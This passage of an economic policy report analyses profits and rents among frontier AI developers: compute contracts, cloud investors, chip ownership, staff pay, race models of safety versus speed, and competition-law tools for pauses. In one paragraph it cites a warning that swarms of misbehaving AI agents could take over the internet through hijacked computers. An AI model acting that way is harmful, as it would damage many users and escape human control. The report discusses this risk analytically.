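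The advantage could also reverse. In mid-November, Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the market price of that computing were a third lower than the contract price, Anthropic would overpay by about $150 billion. Its suppliers would collect that excess as rent, which they could not get from a new contract.

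### Suppliers that own shares in their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers and also own stakes in some of them. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. The staff found that the agreements required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information and limit other developers' access to computing and engineers.

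The deals have since grown. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other compute agreements. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

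Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google has risen to about $121.3 billion. Together, these commitments are more than four times the new and promised financing from the two companies. Most of the money for them will therefore have to come from customers or investors other than Amazon and Google.

Even so, combining the two deals makes the price of each unreliable. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares that other investors would buy for $8 billion, and the developer pays $10 billion for computing that it could rent elsewhere for $8 billion. Both sides end up as they would have if each deal had been priced at $8 billion. But the developer's recorded compute cost is 25 percent too high, so its markup looks too low, and the cloud company's sales look too high. If the developer instead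 sold its shares cheaply in return for cheap computing, the errors would be reversed, and it would seem to have more power over its customers than it does.

When Nvidia invests in an AI developer, its return can include profit on its own chips. If Anthropic spent $10 billion from Nvidia on renting Nvidia machines through a cloud company, the proportions in the first table imply that Nvidia would get back $5 billion in sales, of which $3.3 billion would be operating profit. Nvidia would in effect have paid $6.7 billion for its Anthropic shares. Nvidia gets no such discount if Anthropic would have rented the same machines anyway, or if Nvidia would have sold the chips to another buyer, which is likely during a shortage.

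Loans can hide part of the price too. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which did not convert into shares because conversion would have taken Amazon past its 12 percent ownership limit. At 8 percent interest, Anthropic would pay about $0.5 billion a year on them. Amazon can recover the loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. An outsider who saw the smaller payments could mistake them for a fall in Anthropic's sales.

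Since the November listing, outsiders can compare what a partner pays for new Anthropic shares with a market price, but they can't do the same for the compute contracts.

The investors have little formal control. Google's ownership limit is 14.99 percent, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. Their influence comes from their supply contracts. Until Anthropic has spent the minimum it owes a supplier, moving work to a cheaper one saves nothing. Anthropic, which depends on these partnerships, also warned investors that its cloud suppliers compete with it, could put their own computing needs first, and could use what they learn about its business to compete with it. The FTC's staff had raised similar concerns.

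The distinction between suppliers and rivals may become even less clear. Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and would then own the site where many developers find models that can run on its competitors' chips.

### Google's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. It still pays for manufacturing and memory, but on this hardware it avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Comparing Google with a developer that rents all its compute can therefore be misleading. In the invented example below, the two firms sell the same tokens at the same price and use the same amount of computing. Costs include the required return on capital.

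| | Developer that rents | Developer that owns its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Compute, at its own cost | 60 | 35 |
| Other costs | 40 | 40 |
| Economic profit | 0 | 25 |
| Economic profit with compute at the market rent | 0 | 0 |

The owner's profit of 25 comes from its chips, since it has no more power over the buyers of its tokens than its rival does. It could earn the same 25 by giving up its models and renting the chips out. Google rents TPUs to outsiders, including Anthropic, so the market rent is a realistic measure of what it gives up by using them for Gemini. To find out whether Gemini earns monopoly rents, an economist would have to count the market rent on its TPUs as a cost. Outsiders can't do this from Google's published accounts.

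When computing is plentiful, a developer that owns its chips can charge less because it avoids paying a supplier's markup and then adding its own, a problem economists call double marginalisation. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 2, so that the most profitable price is twice marginal cost. A developer that rents computing at 10 per unit charges 20, while one that makes its own for 6 charges 12. During a shortage this price difference disappears, because the owner could rent the unit to somebody else for 10, which raises its most profitable price to 20.

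An owner could also price its tokens below a renting rival's costs. In the table's example, it could charge 75 and still cover its own costs, while a rival that matched this price would lose 25. The owner would give up all its profit on the chips, which makes sense only if it expects to gain more later. Google has a reason to hesitate because it profits from Anthropic as both a supplier and a shareholder.

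Using TPUs reduces a developer's dependence on Nvidia but not on TSMC, which manufactures both TPUs and Nvidia's chips. More competition among chip designers could even raise TSMC's share of the rent, because the designers would bid against one another for capacity at the same factories.

### What researchers take

Staff can capture part of the rent as pay, before it is counted as profit. Anthropic's employee bill was $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per worker each month, according to Kabir (2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That implies about 5,300 workers at an average of nearly $1.3 million a year each. If that was the third quarter of 2026, the bill was 10 percent of revenue.

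How much of this is rent depends on what the same people could earn outside the industry. If they could earn an average of $400,000 a year there, the excess would be about $1.2 billion a quarter, or 7 percent of third-quarter revenue. The $400,000 is a guess, and an average is a poor guide to the few researchers who know how to train a frontier model. Their skill is scarce in the same way as TSMC's factory space, since it takes years to learn and much of the learning requires access to a frontier developer's computers.

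Recorded pay can understate what staff receive. When a company pays in shares, American accounting rules generally base the expense on the shares' value on the grant date, so later gains never appear as a cost. An employee who received shares well before Anthropic's listing may have gained far more than the recorded expense.

High pay is a real cost to Anthropic, because a researcher it underpaid could move to OpenAI or Google. For the industry as a whole, it is partly a rent, because several developers with large revenues push salaries up by competing for the same people. If their revenues fell together, much of the pay would probably fall too, and most researchers would stay in the field. If instead one developer pulled ahead and its rivals' revenues fell, it could pay its staff less and keep more of the rent.

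## Do high profits make AI firms more careful or less?

A developer that keeps its margin can better afford to hold a model back for more testing than one that passes most of it on to chip makers and staff. That is an argument for tolerating some monopoly rent in an industry where accidents could be very harmful. The counterargument is that the hope of earning such rents makes the companies hurry.

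### What secure profits can buy

The invented firm from the start of this report earns 80 a year above its serving costs. If it tests its model for six extra weeks and has nothing else to sell meanwhile, it gives up about 9. That still leaves an economic profit of about 36 if the model was cheap to develop, but if the model was expensive, the firm goes from barely breaking even to losing nearly 10.

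A delay costs both firms the same 9. Profit makes that cost bearable, but the firm still needs a reason to accept it. One possible reason is that a profitable firm has more to lose from an accident.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a court ordered the responsible developer to pay $300 billion, a firm worth $50 billion would go bankrupt after paying a sixth of the bill, while the shareholders of a firm worth $2 trillion would bear all of it. The more valuable firm therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent the accident, if courts would hold it liable.

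This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and no company is worth enough to pay for harm on that scale. A developer that weighs only its own losses will take too little care, and Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else.

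### Banks with something to lose

Economists have tested the same argument on banks. The US government insures deposits, so depositors have little reason to demand more interest from a reckless bank. If the bank fails, its shareholders lose its charter, or licence, and the future profits the charter would have brought. *Closure Rules, Market Power* describes models in which shareholders keep the charter only if the bank stays solvent.

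Suppose a bank's shareholders have invested 5, and the charter is worth V to them. Safe loans earn 2 for certain. Risky loans earn 12 half the time and lose 30 the other half, which ruins the bank and costs the insurer 25. The risky loans lose 9 on average, but the shareholders can lose only their 5 and the charter, so their average gain is 3.5 − V/2. They will prefer the risky loans only if the charter is worth less than 3.

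Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after decades of working well. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. He found that banks with a high market value relative to their book value held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits. The interest rates are the better evidence, because a high market value raises the measured capital ratio by itself. Uninsured depositors, whose own money was at stake, evidently thought these banks were safer.

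Later work mostly supports the link between valuable charters and caution. In 1996 Rebecca Demsetz, Marc Saidenberg and Philip Strahan found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital and took less risk with their assets. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2000 that capital requirements alone can make banks less careful, because holding capital is expensive and reduces the future profits that encourage caution.

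Economists are less sure that protecting banks from competition makes them safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that a bank with market power charges its borrowers more interest, which can push them into riskier projects. In a 2010 model by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo, more competition gave banks safer borrowers but also reduced the interest that covers losses on bad loans. As the number of banks increased, the banks' risk of failure first fell and then rose.

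The effect on borrowers has no obvious counterpart in AI, but the charter argument does, because a reckless developer could also leave others to bear most of the damage. However, a bank whose gamble succeeds earns more interest without taking over the banking industry, while AI developers may expect a much larger reward for getting ahead.

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

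In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same s, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because either project would work with probability s. The team therefore expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the cut costs it ε/n. Gain and cost are equal when

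s = µ / (en)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, where µ is the importance of skill relative to the speed gained by cutting precautions, and enmity is how much each team minds a rival winning. When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the teams take every precaution if µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams is more than 1. Otherwise, each additional team or an increase in enmity makes the race more dangerous, and a larger µ makes it safer.

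If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the least capable teams choose the lowest safety levels. Each team's equilibrium safety level is x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1, and the most capable team always wins.

If every team's capability is public, safety depends on the leader's lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. This is worthwhile if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is enmity, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that doesn't make overtaking worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a disaster follows 70 percent of the time.

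The table applies these formulas to a few invented cases. The percentages are chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
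| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, except in the last pair of rows, where a race among five teams that know only their own capability is safer than a race between two. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

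AI developers know a good deal about each other's released models, which anyone can test, but less about unreleased ones, so the industry is somewhere between the last two columns. The race model simplifies a lot by assuming a single race with a single prize, where only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer could cause one, extra firms would add risk even where they reduce it in the model.

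### Profits in hand and profits in prospect

The race model doesn't include profits that a firm already earns, but we can add them. Let R be the value of a firm's existing business, which it keeps if a rival wins and loses in a disaster. Let G be the additional value it gets from winning. Its own success is then worth R + G, a rival's success is worth R, and a disaster is worth nothing. Rescaling these values so that success is worth 1 gives

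e = G / (R + G)

Existing profits lower e and so encourage caution, while profits that only the winner will earn raise e and discourage it. With five teams, µ = 2 and no information about capability, the chance of disaster is 60 percent if the firms have no existing profits. It falls to 20 percent if existing profits (R) equal the winner's prize (G), and rises to 47 percent if the prize then triples.

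Existing profits make a firm more careful only if it would keep them after a rival won. Suppose R and G are both 50, but the firm would lose 40 of its existing 50 if a rival won, because customers would move to the winner. With that 40 now dependent on winning, e rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent, although the firm's current profits are the same. Frontier developers are probably closer to this case, since a new model on OpenRouter loses most of its share to rivals' newer models within a year.

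*AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits the model to technologies where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. The market evidence on the first condition is mixed, since leaders have changed often and imitators have followed within months. But companies act on what they expect, and Anthropic's investors expect large profits later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was advertising a total market of $30 trillion. That figure is potential revenue for the whole industry, and no single company will earn most of it, but it suggests a very large G.

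A larger prize also attracts more competitors. Suppose it costs 20 to enter the race and the winner earns 100. If all teams have the same chance of winning and we ignore disasters, up to five can enter without the average team losing money. Doubling the prize makes room for ten. In the no-information case with e = 1 and µ = 2, going from five teams to ten raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. The high cost of frontier training and the shortage of chips limit this effect, because few companies can afford to enter.

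### Can shelter from rivals make a firm careless?

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." A firm in that position might test its models thoroughly, or it might neglect testing because its customers can't leave. A developer whose agents delete files or leak data will lose business if customers have a good alternative, but may only receive complaints if they don't. Regulators may also hesitate to suspend a product that many companies and public agencies can't replace.

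Competition can also reward safety directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it sometimes works with customers too. He also acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over rivals' safety practices but speeds up the field.

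Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if the best safety practices are still far from adequate. Recruits and customers also reward only what they can see, so a public test report may attract them more than careful security work that outsiders don't know about.

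High profits would also leave a few people in control of a powerful technology. Karpf thinks a handful of lightly regulated companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he doesn't trust the leader to set the pace either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year.

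This structure makes it equally hard for shareholders to force a release or a delay, so Anthropic's caution depends heavily on the judgement of its founders and trustees.

### Bills that continue during a pause

A high margin doesn't let a firm delay a release if the margin is a quasi-rent that the firm has already promised to others. The hypothetical firm with the expensive model needed its whole margin to repay its investors. If it had rented its training compute on a long contract, it would owe most of that money whether or not it sold the model.

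Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, including which computing bills would continue. The payments Anthropic has already promised would total about $17 billion over 90 days, roughly its revenue for the third quarter. Postponing one model wouldn't stop that revenue, because the older models would stay on sale. The delay would hurt Anthropic if customers left for a rival's newer model while its bills stayed the same.

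Anthropic has money to fall back on, but most of it came from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's funds at $131 billion before the share sale, enough to cover 90 days of compute payments more than seven times over, even with no revenue. Like profits, this cash can pay for caution, but investors supplied it in the hope of much larger profits later.

The cost of pausing also depends on the chip market. During a shortage, a developer that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers or run safety tests. If chips were plentiful, the developer's chips might sit idle while it still paid full price for them. A fall in the price of computing would therefore make pausing more expensive for a company with long contracts, while making training cheaper for its competitors.

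### What the companies have promised, and what they have done

Anthropic's safety policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the new version replaced the pause with nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and some safeguards recommended for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

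Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the original promise and $380 billion when it dropped the promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It had nearly a hundred times as much to lose, yet its formal commitment became weaker. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charter argument, although competition was also much more intense by then.

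The revised policy still provides for delaying a dangerous model, but only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead" (quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, 2026). This closely resembles the race model's public-information case, where the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Sharma describes a related check, which requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

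Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will take on embedded evaluators (outside experts with the same access as employees) by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Amodei's September essay also commits Anthropic to the evaluators and leaves limits on speed to industry-wide coordination, parts of which he thinks are legally difficult without government support. Filings are better evidence than essays because a company can be liable for misleading investors. But they are still poor evidence of what the company would do in a crisis, and lawyers have a strong incentive to list rivals as a risk.

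Researchers and other staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reported in November that both companies had much more powerful models than they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

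A company that holds back a model can still compete. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A model that capable can also speed up the company's own AI research, so the company gives up sales but keeps much of its advantage over rivals. In late November Amodei promised a small restriction on such use. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to research on making future models more capable.

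The clearest example of costly conduct is a delay that Amodei disclosed at the same time. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

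Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Apart from these two steps and the models that both companies have kept off the market, most of the evidence consists of policies, promises and warnings. Even the evidence of the delay comes from the company's own account, and outsiders don't know how much revenue or ground the company lost. Still, the delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept one without an agreement with its rivals, at least when it has a large reserve of investors' cash.

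## What should competition authorities do under each reading?

A developer that decides alone to delay a model breaks no competition law, but it may break the law by agreeing with rivals on the same delay. Competition authorities therefore affect how cautious the industry can be as well as how much it charges. Most of their tools would help customers if the developers' profits are monopoly rents, but would discourage new models if the profits are returns on earlier spending.

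### When is a high price illegal?

American law lets a company charge a monopoly price if it won and kept its monopoly fairly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reasoned that the chance to charge such prices, at least for a while, encourages companies to take risks and innovate. Even if an economist proved that Anthropic earned a monopoly rent, the government would still have to show that the company broke the law by improperly excluding rivals, merging unlawfully or colluding.

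EU law goes further and forbids a dominant firm to impose unfair prices. Under the test from the *United Brands* case (1978), an authority checks whether the gap between price and cost is excessive, and then whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. British law has a similar prohibition. Excessive-pricing cases work best for old medicines. In 2021 the drug maker Aspen agreed with the European Commission to cut the prices of six off-patent cancer drugs by an average of 73 percent. Aspen no longer had development costs to recover. An authority that challenged the price of a frontier model, however, would first have to decide what the model cost and how long it will last.

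The authority would also have to prove dominance. European courts presume it when a firm has half the market and seldom find it below 40 percent. Du put OpenAI's share at 34 percent. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can avoid this requirement by opening a market investigation, which lets it cap prices or force a sale without finding that anyone broke the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport company BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted.

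### Mergers and exclusive deals

A merger between two developers threatens customers under both readings. Suppose a fifth of the customers who would leave the first developer after a price rise would move to the second, and the second keeps 80 percent of its price after the cost of serving customers. The merged firm would then recover 16 cents of every dollar of sales the first loses, which makes raising the first's price more attractive than it was before the merger. The 16 cents is the same whether the 80 percent margin is a monopoly rent or repays the cost of a model.

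How much a merger saves depends on the reading. In the invented example, two firms with the expensive model each pay 80.5 a year for it, and after a merger they could drop one of the two models. If both firms are barely breaking even, one may close even if the authority blocks the merger. With the cheap model, both can survive alone, so blocking the merger does little harm. In either case, the saving doesn't reduce the cost of serving another customer, so the merged firm has little reason to pass it on through lower prices.

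Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' market shares. With the index already at 2,086 on Du's figures, a merger between firms with 10 and 6 percent of the market would add 120 and trigger the presumption. Merger rules are harder to apply to partnerships. The CMA examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, and concluded that none qualified for a merger review.

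Cases against exclusionary conduct depend less on how economists interpret profits, because courts look at what the firm did to its rivals. In 2024 an American judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine. A year later the judge barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for search and for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. According to *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, businesses would find it far harder to replace an AI supplier than a search engine, because they build software, contracts and staff training around it. If so, exclusive deals could do more damage in AI than in search.

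American courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, so a monopoly case would be easier to bring against Nvidia than against a developer. If the target's profits turned out to be ordinary returns, the main harm from the case would be to long contracts that help finance investment. A data-centre company may build only if a developer promises to rent the building for years. An authority can limit this harm by banning clauses that stop a supplier or customer from dealing with others, without restricting the contract's length.

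### Forced access, price caps and break-up

An authority could make developers sell rivals access to their models, or make chip owners rent out computing, at a price it sets. It could also cap the price that every customer pays. Either way, it has to estimate the firm's costs. For the invented firm, total cost is 54.5 with the cheap model and 100.5 with the expensive one. If the authority assumes the cheap model and caps revenue at 54.5, but the firm built the expensive one, the firm loses 46 and won't build another. If the authority assumes the expensive model but the firm built the cheap one, the cap has no effect and customers keep paying 45.5 more than the firm's costs.

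Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now. They think price regulation would be a disaster for AI even if the industry were a natural monopoly, and not only because cost is hard to measure. Because experts disagree about how AI will improve, many companies have to make large bets, most of which will fail. Under utility regulation, officials would instead choose the quality standards or the company, and they would probably choose badly. Goldstein and Salib also cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. A market with a few highly profitable leading developers and imitators a few months behind may be close to that level of competition.

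That advice depends on imitators continuing to catch up. If they fell years behind, the leaders would keep their profits for longer and have less reason to innovate. Even then, a price cap would suit the industry poorly, because customers would move on to a newer model before officials finished studying the old one's costs.

Forced access to models could also shorten their commercial life, because rivals that could freely train on a developer's outputs would copy its abilities sooner. The hypothetical firm with the expensive model, which roughly breaks even now, would then lose a lot of money. Wider access to the strongest models would also make them easier to misuse, and an authority that ordered a developer to hand over a model's parameters could not undo the handover.

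Requiring access to computing has a different problem. During a shortage, any chips an authority assigns to one developer come from another, and a price below the market rate only moves the scarcity rent to whoever gets the chips. The case for intervening would be stronger after a crash. According to the same draft, newcomers could buy long-lived networks cheaply when the telecoms boom ended in 2001. But if AI chips are as short-lived as the draft assumes, newcomers could not count on similar bargains.

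Splitting a developer in two duplicates its development costs. Suppose each half of the invented firm has revenue of 50, spends 10 on serving and needs its own model. With the expensive model, each half loses 40.5. With the cheap model, each earns 5.5, so competition could cut the price by at most 11 percent before both lost money. Even with the cheap model, the case that most favours a break-up, most of the old profit of 45.5 pays for a second model instead of going to customers. A second developer might find better ideas, which would be worth more than the price cut, but the race model suggests it would usually also make the race more dangerous.

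Separating businesses at different stages of production avoids this duplication. If an authority made Google sell its chip business, nobody would need to train a second model alongside Gemini, but Google could no longer supply itself with chips at cost.

### Taxing the rent and sparing the return

A tax can take part of a monopoly rent without changing which models a developer builds. Let K be the cost of a model, M its margin over serving costs a year later, and r the return that investors require. The model's economic profit is M − (1 + r)K. If the government taxes exactly that amount at a rate t, the firm keeps

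(1 − t) × [M − (1 + r)K]

This is positive whenever the untaxed profit was positive, so the firm still builds every model that was worth building. Now suppose the tax allows the firm to deduct a return of only a, which is less than r. The firm then keeps

(1 − t) × [M − (1 + r)K] − t(r − a)K

The second term penalizes investment, and the penalty grows with the cost of the model. The table applies a 50 percent tax to two models that each earn 80 above serving costs, when investors require a 15 percent return.

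| Economic profit | Model costing 30 | Model costing 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | 45.5 | 5.25 |
| After a tax on economic profit | 22.75 | 2.6 |
| After a tax on accounting profit, with no allowance for the required return | 20.5 | −2.25 |
| After a tax on the whole margin over serving costs | 5.5 | −34.75 |

The firm builds the cheaper model under all three taxes, but it builds the more expensive one only if the government taxes economic profit alone. If a government mistakes the whole margin for rent and taxes it, firms therefore won't build the models that were barely worth building before the tax, although the government will still see successful firms paying.

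Failures make the tax harder to design. Suppose each model costs 30, and half succeed while the rest earn nothing. Before tax, a developer expects to gain 5.5 per model. If the government takes half of the 45.5 that each success earns and refunds nothing for failures, the developer expects to lose 5.9. To avoid discouraging investment, the government would have to refund half of every loss, which means paying failed AI companies.

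The United States taxed excess profits during the Second World War and let companies exempt either a share of their prewar earnings or a return on their invested capital. Anthropic has no earlier period of normal profit, so only the second method would work, and officials would have to value its models and data first. A tax on developers would also leave their suppliers' rents untaxed.

The windfall clause avoids much of this. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary size, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. World output is about $110 trillion, so that would be $1.1 trillion a year. For such a profit to be an ordinary 15 percent return, the company would need more than $7 trillion of capital, about eight times the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has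 promised to spend on purchases and leases over many years. A mistaken reading is therefore unlikely at that size. The clause would also reduce the prize for winning in the race model, which would weaken the incentive to cut corners. But it depends on companies volunteering and on someone enforcing the promise against a very powerful winner, and it would not affect today's profits.

### Testing together, setting standards and slowing down

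*AI & Antitrust* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2021) found that several ways for AI developers to cooperate on making development safer could conflict with competition law, and that careful design could reduce the risk.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification.

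Shared testing carries the least risk. If developers exchange test results that reveal dangers but each decides for itself what to release, they still compete. However, they could also reveal costs, prices or launch dates in the same meetings. Common release standards are riskier, because the companies that write them could choose tests that suit their own models or that small rivals can't afford.

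An agreement to slow down resembles the output restrictions that courts usually treat as illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows that the legal risk depends heavily on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer and others with similar models stop work until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with an outside auditor, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. The commitments and checks that would keep firms to a pause are also evidence of an agreement.

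The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), American engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the transaction. A cautious company lawyer would still worry about years of litigation.

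A suit described in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) already accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about $7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of $7 billion of subscriptions by 5 percent, the damages would be $350 million, which American antitrust law would triple to just over $1 billion. Plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the conspirators.

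EU law is more flexible in form. It exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. The agreement must also not allow the firms to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market, and a pause that included every leading developer would probably fail that condition.

### The exemption before Congress

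American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for replacing them with a statute. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter Chinese companies that train on their models' outputs. The article recommends following the precedent of cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress protected information sharing by law in 2015. It argues that guidance alone won't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its writers advised the sponsors of the bill it recommends, so the article is advocacy, although the testimony supports its main complaint.

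The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or agree to delay developing or releasing AI to reduce those risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks.

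Endorsers quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) say the bill does not excuse anticompetitive conduct, but its clause ruling out price-fixing, market-sharing and exchanges of cost information applies only to the information-sharing protection, not to agreements to delay. Companies that fixed prices during a pause would struggle to show that safety was their only purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the clause to both. Companies would need no approval before starting a delay, the notice would stay secret, and the protection has no expiry date. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well, and let either agency seek an injunction.

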